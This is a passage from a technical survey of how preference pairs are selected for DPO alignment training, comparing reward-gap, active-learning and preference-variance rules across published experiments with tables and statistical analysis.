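| 1 | 17.6 / 13.4 | 16.4 / 13.1 | 40.5 / 43.9 | 42.2 / 45.7 |
| 2 | 23.1 / 22.5 | 23.8 / 24.2 | 42.5 / 49.2 | 46.4 / 50.6 |
| 3 | 29.0 / 30.9 | 32.3 / 33.9 | 44.5 / 53.1 | 48.5 / 55.0 |

After three rounds, BeeS was 3 to 4 points ahead with length controlled, and its models wrote slightly shorter answers. For the base model, BeeS was behind after the first round.

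Choosing the best and worst of several answers already favours large external gaps. The further gain from selection suggests that many pairs chosen this way with one reward model are still ambiguous when judged by another source. But selection saves only training time here, because the model still has to answer all 20,000 prompts and the reward model has to score the answers. These steps took about 3.5 hours per round on four A100 processors.

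### Small gaps can hurt DPO and still hold good answers

Pang and colleagues agree that small-gap pairs are poor training data for DPO. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The group with the largest differences gave the highest win rates, and results worsened as the differences shrank.

They also ran DPO on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings, so the label carried almost no information. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were poor. Mistral-7B's rose slightly from 2.4%, to 4.2% with good responses and 3.3% with poor ones. These differences are small, but they suggest that the absolute quality of the responses can't make up for the lack of a real preference between them.

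MixDPO takes the pairs in order from large to small rating differences and ends with the supervised stage. That stage helps only if it is limited to the pairs with the smallest differences. With a limit of 0.5, it gave the gain described earlier, but moving the 18,653 pairs with a difference below 1 to supervised training reduced the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all pairs.

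Supervised training on the chosen responses is not a good substitute for DPO in general. When Pang and colleagues used it on all of UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate was 0.3%, well below the starting model's. The benefit seems to depend on using a suitable loss for each part of the data.

In another test, they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so DPO trained on the hardest pairs and supervised training used the slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. This supports their choice of pairs, but also shows that a modest number of misplaced pairs can remove the advantage. When they used a reward model's scores instead of the original ratings, the win rate was 7.1%.

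MixDPO's advantage also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model's win rate was 16.6%, below the 20.4% for ordinary DPO.

Pang and colleagues suspect that small-gap pairs do harm through likelihood displacement, because the two responses in such a pair tend to be similar. Their comparisons give this explanation little support. Three losses designed to prevent displacement and a filter based on CHES, the similarity score of Razin and colleagues, all gave lower win rates than ordinary DPO. Unreliable labels may be a more important cause of the harm.

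### A large overall gap can hide a conflict

A reward gap combines differences in several qualities into one number. An answer that is far more helpful than another but less honest can still have a clearly higher total score. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback.

Their rule needs only one label per pair, which records the better response on one aspect. They train a small reward model for each aspect and use it to estimate the gaps for pairs labelled on other aspects. They then correct for length bias, scale each gap to between −1 and 1, and add up the gaps on the aspects the label does not cover. The pair's preference divergence is the negative of this sum, and the rule keeps the pairs with the lowest divergence.

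For example, suppose one response is labelled as more helpful. If the estimated gaps for honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the divergence is −2.3, and the pair ranks near the top. If the gaps are −0.7, −0.5 and 0.3, the divergence is +0.9, and the rule drops the pair. The method therefore still favours large gaps, but several separate judgments have to support the label.

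The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback. The reward-agreement rule uses one reward model for all aspects and resembles Deng and colleagues' approach.

| Training pairs | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| All | 21.1% | 15.2% |
| Random 30% | 19.6% | 14.7% |
| Reward agreement, 30% | 23.3% | 19.6% |
| Lowest divergence, 30% | 26.1% | 21.0% |

The method took 18.6 GPU-hours, including the time to select pairs, compared with 33.6 for the full dataset. Its advantage over using all pairs grew on versions of the data that Zhang and colleagues built with more conflicts. At the highest level of conflict, the length-controlled win rate was 24.7% for the selected pairs and 16.4% for all pairs.

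Training on the pairs with the highest divergence instead made the model worse than it was before DPO. The same happened on a private dataset from Taobao Live, a shopping service. On a scale where 1 means as good as the starting model, the model trained on the selected half of the data scored 1.53, the one trained on all the data scored 1.33, and the one trained on the half with the highest divergence scored 0.93.

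Zhang and colleagues treat a conflict between aspects as mainly a fault in the data, not a trade-off. That is reasonable when the aspects are compatible. But a model that has to balance helpfulness against safety needs examples in which the two conflict, and this rule would remove many of them.

### The worst answer is not always the best rejected response

If larger gaps are always better, a developer who samples many answers to a prompt should pair the best with the worst. The gap between them grows with the number of samples. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst of five answers is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 is 2.7 below.

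Researchers who paired the best and worst of up to 200 answers per prompt found that results declined as the number of answers grew. They tested rejected answers from different points in the reward distribution and got better results about two standard deviations below the mean than at the minimum. Pairing the best of all the answers with the worst of a random five was simpler and also worked. The lowest-scoring answers are often broken in ways the model rarely repeats, so training against them may teach it little about its usual mistakes.

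Requiring a minimum gap has a similar effect on the choice of rejected responses. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varies this minimum in Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method that builds pairs from the model's own answers and those of a stronger teacher. As the required rating difference rose from 1 to 5, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. The larger gaps came from worse rejected responses, whose average rating dropped from 3.70 to 0.92, while the average for chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0.

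The experiment didn't measure whether each of these pairs was less informative. Changing the minimum gap also changed the number of training steps, so differences in win rate could come from the quality of the pairs, their quantity, or both.

### What a filter for large gaps can lose

The most obvious loss from requiring a large external gap is fine distinctions, because the rule would discard near misses like the mathematics example from Di and colleagues. BeeS would probably rank them low too. Its experiments cover summaries and general conversation, not mathematics or factual detail, so they can't show how much models lose on tasks where small differences matter.

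No single minimum gap suits every dataset. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that reduces the influence of pairs once their implicit reward gap passes a limit. The limit had to be low for data with small gaps but reliable rankings, and higher for data with large gaps. On the small-gap data, setting the limit at the 99.9th percentile caused repetitive text and a sharp drop in performance. On the large-gap data, even the 95th percentile was too low.

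Disagreement with a reward model can also reflect a legitimate preference that the model doesn't share. Djuhera and colleagues found such disagreement in most task categories and take this as support for filtering by reward. The same filter would remove a community's preferences if they differ from the majority's. Suppose a minority of users want formal answers, and a general reward model scores casual ones 2 points higher. Pairs that record the minority's preference then have an external gap of −2. BeeS's lower limit gives them a probability of 0 from the external gap, so they rank at the bottom even though their labels are correct for those users.

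*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses this filter. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, the method keeps the pairs in which a general reward model scores the minority's preferred response lower than the rejected one. It drops the other pairs because they only repeat widely shared preferences. The filter keeps between a third and a half of the data, and the paper reports data efficiency of 170 to 280%. This is evidence that pairs with negative gaps can be the useful ones when the labels come from a known group.

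That experiment trained reward models, so it doesn't show how much a policy trained with DPO on large-gap pairs would neglect minority preferences. AlpacaEval is unlikely to detect such neglect, because a single judge applies the same general standard to every answer. A direct test would train one policy on large-gap pairs and another on a random sample of the same size, then ask people from each group to compare the two policies' answers.

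## Choosing pairs before their labels are known

A developer who pays people to compare responses has to choose pairs before anyone has labelled them. A model can write thousands of responses, but the budget may cover only a few hundred comparisons. Researchers call this problem active learning. Until an annotator picks the better response, a pair has no DPO loss, and its implicit reward gap has a size but no sign.

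### The expected weight of an unlabelled pair

Suppose the model gives one response a probability $p$ of winning, and the annotator picks that response with probability $q$. The gradient weight will be $1-p$ if the annotator picks it and $p$ otherwise, so the expected weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = q(1-p) + (1-q)p$$

If either response is equally likely to be labelled as preferred, $q = 1/2$ and the expected weight is $1/2$ whatever the reward gap. If the label follows the model's predicted probability, $q = p$ and the expected weight is $2p(1-p)$, which is largest when the gap is zero.

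A model can also be confidently wrong. Let $p$ now refer to the response that the model favours. The formula can then be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \tfrac12 + (1-2q)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

The expected weight therefore rises with the size of the gap only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

| Size of implicit gap | Coin toss | Label follows the model's belief | Model wrong 70% of the time |
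|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Expected loss rises with the gap much more readily than expected weight does. If the model is wrong on 20% of pairs with a gap of 4, their expected loss is 0.82, above the 0.693 of a pair with no gap, but their expected weight is only 0.21. This is because a few confident errors add a lot of loss, while the weight can't exceed 1. Loss and weight rank labelled pairs in the same order, but their averages over unknown labels can rank pairs differently.

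Whether to label pairs with small or large gaps thus depends on how reliable the model's confidence is. A large expected weight doesn't make a label useful, since a label chosen by coin toss has an expected weight of one half but carries no information about which response is better. The Fisher information that one label carries about the gap is $p(1-p)$, which also peaks at a gap of zero.

### Active Preference Learning

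Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, chose the largest gaps. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Sample a few thousand prompts and generate two responses to each with the current model.
2. Compute the absolute implicit reward gap of each pair and keep the 128 largest.
3. Ask GPT-4 which response in each pair is better.
4. Retrain from the starting model on all the pairs labelled so far.

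They argue that DPO gives the largest weights to pairs that the model gets confidently wrong, and that such errors are common early in training. When they checked the selected pairs against GPT-4's labels, they found that the model was confidently wrong on many of them. But the absolute gap also selects pairs that the model gets confidently right, and labels for those pairs are largely wasted.

A variant first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model is least certain what to write, then ranks the pairs by gap. The experiments used two models with about 0.8 billion parameters, one completing film reviews (IMDB) and one summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR). The table shows win rates averaged over nine random seeds, against the starting model for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit posts.

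| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Largest gap | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| IMDB, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| IMDB, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| IMDB, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| TL;DR, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| TL;DR, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| TL;DR, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| TL;DR, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

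Selecting pairs by gap made no clear difference in the first round, when every implicit reward gap was still zero and the pairs could not be ranked. In later rounds, it beat random selection by 1 to 6 points.

In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline that chooses the pairs with the lowest preference certainty. They attribute it to Muldrew and colleagues, whose method chooses the pairs with the highest certainty. On reasoning problems, with 300 labels per round, the baseline beat random selection in four of six settings after four rounds. On a set of physics problems, for instance, Llama-3-8B scored 14.5% with the baseline and 9.6% with random selection, but on the MATH benchmark the baseline was a point behind.

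Both small and large gaps have beaten random selection, but on different tasks and models, so neither result establishes a general rule. Xu and colleagues also found that the choice of method mattered less for the stronger model. On GSM8K, the final scores of the methods they compared were within 1.3 points of each other for Qwen3-4B, but spread over 9 points for Llama-3-8B.

### ActiveDPO and rules that ignore the gap

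The gap shows what the model currently predicts, not how much evidence supports the prediction. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, look for pairs unlike those already labelled. Let $\varphi$ be the gradient of one response's implicit reward minus the gradient of the other's. The matrix $V$ adds up $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over all labelled pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. With high probability, the error in the model's estimate of a pair's reward gap is bounded by

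$$|\Delta - \Delta^*| \le \nu\sqrt{\varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true gap, and $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same for every candidate pair. ActiveDPO labels the pair with the largest square-root term, which is also the pair with the largest error bound.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, and nine labelled pairs all have a $\varphi$ of length 1 along the first. With the identity matrix added, $V$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another such pair would score $\sqrt{1/10} \approx 0.32$, while a pair with a $\varphi$ of length 1 along the second parameter would score 1. ActiveDPO picks the pair with the higher score, then updates $V$, which lowers the scores of similar pairs for the next choice.

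The proof applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one step remains unproved for transformers, the type of network used in language models. It also assumes that every reward lies between −1 and 1, so no true gap exceeds 2. A label then carries at least 42% of the information it would carry at a gap of zero, so leaving the gap out of the rule does little harm. Real DPO runs can produce much larger gaps, at which a label may carry almost no information. Also, a high bound doesn't prove that the actual error is large.

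Full gradients are too large to store, so ActiveDPO computes gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compresses them to 8,192 numbers. In each round of the experiments, it chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. It generally produced the highest average rewards with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. However, the reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the final answers, so the test mainly measures how well each policy learned that reward model's preferences. The test also used only 100 prompts per task.

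Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that early in training, large gaps reveal the model's errors, but later they mostly mark pairs that the model already ranks correctly. This fits the expected-weight formula, in which large gaps lose their advantage once the model is right more than half the time. Gap size can't explain good results in the first round, when all the gaps are zero.

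Another of their experiments shows that the best data depends on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different datasets, then trained both versions with DPO on each of three sets of preference pairs. The set that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, also leave out the gap, but they choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. They prove that after $n$ labels, the policy's shortfall from the ideal is roughly proportional to

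$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the chosen pairs and measures how precisely those pairs determine each direction in parameter space. $I$ measures how much an error in that direction would change what the policy writes. This criterion therefore doesn't use labels on directions that hardly affect the policy's responses, whereas ActiveDPO might. Under the proof's assumptions, the same expression limits DPO and any other method of learning from those labels.

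In a synthetic test with 12 features, the shortfall was 58–61% smaller than with ActiveDPO, but ActiveDPO had to choose all its pairs in one batch, so it could not learn between rounds. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on half of the 160,800 pairs had a higher win rate when that half was chosen by this criterion rather than arbitrarily.

### Preference variance

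Rather than scoring pairs, one can choose which prompts deserve labels. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample five responses to each prompt and score them with an external reward model. For every two responses $i$ and $j$, the difference in scores gives a probability $p_{ij}$ that $i$ is better. The prompt's preference variance is

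$$\text{PVar} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\big(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of responses. It ranges from 0, when all the responses have the same score, to nearly 0.25.

Because $(p-\tfrac12)^2 = \tfrac14 - p(1-p)$, preference variance is high when the average $p(1-p)$ is low. The rule therefore favors pairs that are far from borderline, as measured by a reward model instead of the policy. This is closer to choosing pairs with large external reward gaps, which tend to have reliable labels.

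Preference variance uses all the responses to a prompt, whereas ordinary reward-gap selection uses only the best and worst. If four responses score 0 and one scores −10, the largest gap is 10, but the preference variance is only 0.10 because six of the ten possible pairs are ties. If the scores are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the largest gap is 8 and the preference variance is 0.20. Preference variance ranks the second prompt higher, while reward-gap selection ranks the first higher, even though its large gap may come from a single broken response or scoring error.

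Guo and colleagues compared the two rules by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on half of the prompts from each of two datasets. They used the responses with the highest and lowest reward-model scores as the chosen and rejected responses. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the raw win rate.

| Dataset and size of reward model | Highest preference variance | Largest reward gap | Lowest preference variance |
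|---|---|---|---|
| HH, 8B | 35.1 / 40.9 | 34.7 / 38.9 | 35.0 / 38.0 |
| HH, 3B | 35.8 / 41.1 | 33.7 / 39.1 | 34.9 / 39.0 |
| HH, 1B | 36.4 / 39.9 | 35.3 / 38.9 | 33.8 / 38.2 |
| WebGPT, 8B | 35.4 / 40.9 | 34.9 / 39.5 | 33.7 / 37.8 |
| WebGPT, 3B | 36.3 / 40.6 | 34.6 / 38.9 | 33.6 / 38.2 |
| WebGPT, 1B | 35.2 / 40.1 | 34.3 / 38.6 | 34.1 / 38.1 |

Preference variance led in every comparison, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so the consistency is stronger evidence than any single difference. The table doesn't support the paper's claim that the advantage grows considerably with the 1B reward model. The length-controlled lead was largest with the 3B model, followed by the 1B and then the 8B, and on HH the raw lead was smallest with the 1B model.

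Another test used existing UltraFeedback pairs for training, but only from the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance. The paper describes the pairs' preference labels as human, although GPT-4 produced them.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Highest 10% | 34.3% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| All | 32.5% | 36.4% | 28.8% |

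A tenth of the labels was thus enough to match the full dataset, and perhaps to beat it slightly. But the test did not include a randomly chosen tenth for comparison. Qi and colleagues' results on other models suggest that a random tenth can come close to the full dataset, so it is unclear how much selecting pairs by preference variance helped.

Guo and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem stating that a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance under the policy's implicit rewards. But the proof assumes that both responses are drawn from the policy and that the chosen one is picked at random rather than by an annotator. When the implicit reward gap is zero, the gradients from random labels cancel out, but those from real labels need not, because real labels favour the better response.

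At the start of training, every implicit reward gap is zero, so the preference variance is zero for every prompt and the theorem implies that the gradient is zero too. If that were true of real labels, DPO could never start learning. More reliable labels explain the experimental gains better than the theorem does.

### "Random Is Hard to Beat"

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive negative result. It compares random selection with the version of Active Preference Learning that ranks prompts by entropy and then pairs by absolute gap. Training was online, so the current policy generated new responses throughout the run.

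The three smaller policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B. Each had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, then 625 steps of DPO with a batch size of 64. Both selection methods had the same labelling budget, and the results are averages over three seeds. The prompts came from sets of 10,000 examples about harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions (UltraFeedback).

The judges were three reward models, DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety), and GPT-5-mini. The same judge labelled the training pairs and determined the trained model's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. Each cell gives the result for random selection, then for active selection.

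| Task and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96.1 / 91.5 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 92.9 / 81.6 |
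| Helpfulness, Skywork | 92.5 / 72.0 | 62.3 / 64.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 / 43.9 | 74.3 / 63.1 | 77.3 / 62.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 45.9 / 53.4 | 42.6 / 61.5 | 53.0 / 56.0 |

A larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on UltraFeedback prompts with three sizes of GPT-5 as judge. Random selection won 54.7% to 49.0% with GPT-5, 58.1% to 51.6% with GPT-5-mini and 53.4% to 49.1% with GPT-5-nano.

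Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Some of the largest differences are unreliable because results varied so much between seeds. With Gemma and Beaver, for example, the standard deviation was about 20 points for both methods.

Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks, in percentage points, to see whether training damaged the models' general abilities. Each cell again gives the result for random selection, then for active selection.

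| Task and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | −1.25 / −0.37 | 0.02 / −0.58 | −9.55 / 0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | −11.54 / −0.88 | −5.33 / −2.07 | −12.35 / −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 0.20 / −0.78 | 1.18 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.23 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 0.06 / 1.18 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 2.24 / 1.20 | 0.80 / 2.57 | 1.29 / 1.39 |
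| Helpfulness, Skywork | −1.56 / −0.36 | 0.56 / −0.58 | 1.30 / 0.42 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 1.11 / −9.42 | 0.85 / 1.66 | 1.20 / 1.37 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | −10.44 / −0.68 | −9.44 / −9.50 | −9.63 / −9.40 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy changed by no more than about 0.3 points with either method.

The large average drops seem to come from occasional runs that collapsed. In one Gemma run with Beaver as judge, responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The model's win rate under that judge was still above 70%.

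Active selection avoided such collapses on the harmlessness prompts, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may make fragile models more stable. On UltraFeedback, however, active selection had an average drop of more than 9 points in three settings, and random selection had none in one of them. Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per round of selection and training, 181 seconds compared with 9.

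Oh and colleagues think that modern models learn most of what they need in pretraining, and that preference training mainly adjusts their style. If so, the current policy's responses are varied and relevant enough that a model learns the same things from a random sample as from selected pairs. This would also explain why Xu and colleagues found smaller differences with a stronger model. But no experiment changed only the amount of pretraining or only the variety of the responses, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

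The selection rule itself may be at fault. A capable policy is probably right about most pairs it is confident about, and labels on those pairs have little effect. Both of the rule's scores also sum log-probabilities over tokens, so they may favour long responses over informative ones.

### How far the result applies to labelled data

The study offers little evidence about how to select pairs that already have labels. Its rule uses the absolute gap because the sign is unknown without a label. With labels, a developer can tell confident errors from confident successes and use held-out loss or a reward model to judge whether an apparent error is really a wrong label.

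The pairs in public datasets also differ from those in Oh and colleagues' experiments. Public datasets contain responses from many models, and perhaps a quarter of their labels are doubtful, so a filter can help by removing bad pairs. In the experiments, the same judge labelled the pairs and measured success, so by that measure the labels contained no systematic errors to remove. A labelled dataset also avoids the twentyfold overhead because it needs no new responses.

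Selecting pairs can still help when the responses are newly generated by the current policy. Deng and colleagues improved iterative DPO this way, but their selection rule did not reduce the number of labels needed. For a developer whose main cost is annotation, a random sample of pairs is a sensible default until a selection rule has outperformed it on the same model and task.

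## How selection rules are compared and why results disagree

Most studies of selection rules for labelled pairs use the same basic test. Researchers score every pair, keep a fixed share, train a model on those pairs with DPO, and ask a judge to compare the model's answers with a fixed set of answers. Most also train separate models on the full dataset and on a random sample of the same size as the selection.

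This test leaves many choices open, and the main studies made different ones.

| Study | Pairs kept | Scoring model | Models trained | Data and share kept | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Lowest held-out loss | Copies of the starting model, each trained on half of the pairs | Four supervised models, 7–9B | UltraFeedback, 50% | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo |
| Qi and colleagues | Smallest signed implicit gap | A published Llama 3 model with preference training | Tulu 3 8B, supervised only | Four datasets, 10% | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o |
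| Deng and colleagues | Large external and implicit gaps | An 8B reward model and a 3B model trained on 2,000 of the pairs | Llama-3-8B, supervised and Instruct | UltraFeedback and a variant, 10% | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Large external gap, small absolute implicit gap | ArmoRM and the starting model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it | Model-written answers to UltraFeedback prompts, 40% | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard |
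| Zhang and colleagues | Middle range of loss difference and implicit gap | The policy after a warm-up and a second model trained on validation pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base | UltraFeedback, 64% | Win rate against the starting model, judged by Qwen3-32B |

The training settings differ too, and no two rows differ only in the selection rule. Gao and colleagues trained for one epoch with beta at 0.01, Deng and colleagues mostly trained for two epochs with beta at 0.1, and Huang and colleagues mainly used SimPO instead of DPO.

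### Choices that can decide the winner

Evaluation settings can change a score by more than most selection rules do. Three studies tested the same public model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, on AlpacaEval 2 before any preference training. Qi and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 2.6%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 12.7%, and *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 18.1%. The judge, the sampling temperature and the prompt format could all contribute to these differences. Comparisons within each study can still be fair, but scores are hard to compare across papers.

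The number of pairs selected usually also determines the number of training steps. With batches of 128, one epoch takes 469 steps on 60,000 pairs but 47 on 6,000. If 47 steps are too few, the winning rule may be the one whose pairs the model learns fastest, whereas if 469 are too many, any small subset will look good. The random sample shows which case applies. The table gives the share of the full dataset's improvement in length-controlled win rate that a random tenth achieved.

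| Starting model | Data | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (Qi and colleagues) | UltraFeedback | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised (Deng and colleagues) | UltraFeedback | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Deng and colleagues) | UltraFeedback | None |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised (Deng and colleagues) | Llama-UltraFeedback | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Deng and colleagues) | Llama-UltraFeedback | 91% |

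In Qi and colleagues' setting, training on a random tenth of the data works nearly as well as training on all of it, so a selection rule can improve only slightly on random choice unless it beats the full dataset. In three of Deng and colleagues' four settings, a random tenth does much worse than the full dataset, and a rule that speeds up learning can gain several points over random choice.

Repeating the 6,000 pairs ten times would instead give every subset the same number of training steps, but the model may memorise the pairs. The two versions measure different things, so a thorough comparison includes both.

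The source of the responses also matters. The model trains on its own answers only in the last row of the table, where a random tenth of the data was almost enough. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy. The length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

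Optimiser settings can favour one method if researchers tune them only for that method. For their main results, Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO but copied the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper. They also trained Llama-3-8B on the selected pairs with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Under the same selection rule, the raw win rate was 18.3% with LoRA and 25.3% with full training. This 7-point difference is larger than most differences between rules.

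The choice of benchmark can also reverse a ranking. Djuhera and colleagues compared five whole datasets, holding all training settings constant. For Llama-3.1-8B, a dataset of programming pairs gave the best score on the coding test HumanEval, 70.7% against 61.6% for UltraFeedback. On six general benchmarks, the programming pairs averaged 60.1%, below both UltraFeedback (64.3%) and the model before DPO (62.9%). A selection rule that favours one type of task could likewise look good or bad depending on the benchmark.

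### How large a difference has to be

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If two models answered separate sets of prompts, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of about 2.0 points. A gap of less than 4 points would then be weak evidence that one model is better.

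Both models answer the same prompts, and many prompts are easy or hard for both. Only the prompts with different outcomes affect the comparison. Suppose model A beats the reference answer on 81 prompts where model B loses, and B beats it on 64 where A loses. A then leads by 17 prompts, or 2.1 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{81+64} = 12$ prompts, or 1.5 points.

Pairing therefore reduces the error by about a quarter in this example, but a 2-point lead still isn't convincing. Detecting a true difference of that size four times out of five would take about 3,500 prompts. Readers can't tell from the two win rates alone how many outcomes differ, so papers need to publish results for each prompt or the standard error of the difference.

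Controlling for length changes both the quantity being estimated and the error in the estimate. The regression removes some of the variation in the verdicts that comes from length, which can make the estimate more precise. But it estimates the effect of length from the same verdicts, which adds uncertainty, especially if one model's answers are much longer than the reference answers. Resampling the prompts many times and refitting the regression each time measures the total error.

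None of this covers the randomness of training. Xiao and colleagues trained two models on three random subsets each, all of the same size. The Tulu model had length-controlled win rates of 28.2%, 29.6% and 30.8%, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. If the standard deviation is 1.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.9 points from this source alone. Averaging five runs per rule reduces that to 0.8 points.

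### Opposite ends of a similar ranking

Qi and colleagues rank UltraFeedback pairs using implicit reward gaps and keep about 6,000 from the bottom of the ranking. Deng and colleagues also use implicit reward gaps to rank UltraFeedback, but keep about 6,000 pairs from the top. Both report better results than random selection.

Sampling error explains part of this conflict. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues' rule beat a random tenth of the data by less than one standard error. It beat the full dataset by 2.7 points in raw win rate, but that lead disappeared with length control, which suggests it came from longer answers. Deng and colleagues' models beat random selection by 7 points in both UltraFeedback settings, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The evidence on this dataset is therefore stronger for selecting pairs with large gaps than for selecting pairs with small ones.

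On UltraFeedback, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit reward gaps left Deng and colleagues' 3B model 46 points below one trained on randomly selected pairs, but Qi and colleagues' model showed no such drop. Sampling error can't explain this difference.

The most plausible cause is that the two scoring models were trained on different preference data. The two selections are opposites only if both models rank the pairs in a similar order. If the two models' gaps are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the tenth of pairs with the lowest gaps under one model has an average gap near the 8th percentile under the other. With a correlation of 0.2, the average is near the 36th percentile, so the selection is much closer to a random sample. Neither study measured this correlation, although this would take only a few hours of computing.

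The starting model may matter too. Deng and colleagues tested a rule called Low-Gap, which keeps pairs whose two responses are about equally hard to predict from the prompt. Like choosing pairs with a small implicit reward gap, this favors close pairs, but it measures closeness differently. Compared with random selection, Low-Gap raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 5.5 points on UltraFeedback and 3.4 on Llama-UltraFeedback, while the supervised model gained 1.6 points on the first and lost 0.5 on the second. A model that already handles clear differences may have more to learn from close pairs. Deng and colleagues' own rule still did better than Low-Gap in all four settings.

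Both studies summed implicit rewards over whole responses, so length normalisation doesn't explain their disagreement. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, divide by length.

Some selection rules that sound different are closely related. Deng and colleagues trained their 3B scoring model on about 3% of UltraFeedback, so nearly all of the gaps it assigns are held-out gaps. Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps is the same as keeping the pairs with the lowest held-out losses, which is Selective DPO with a smaller scoring model and a stricter budget. The agreement between the two studies is therefore partly a replication.

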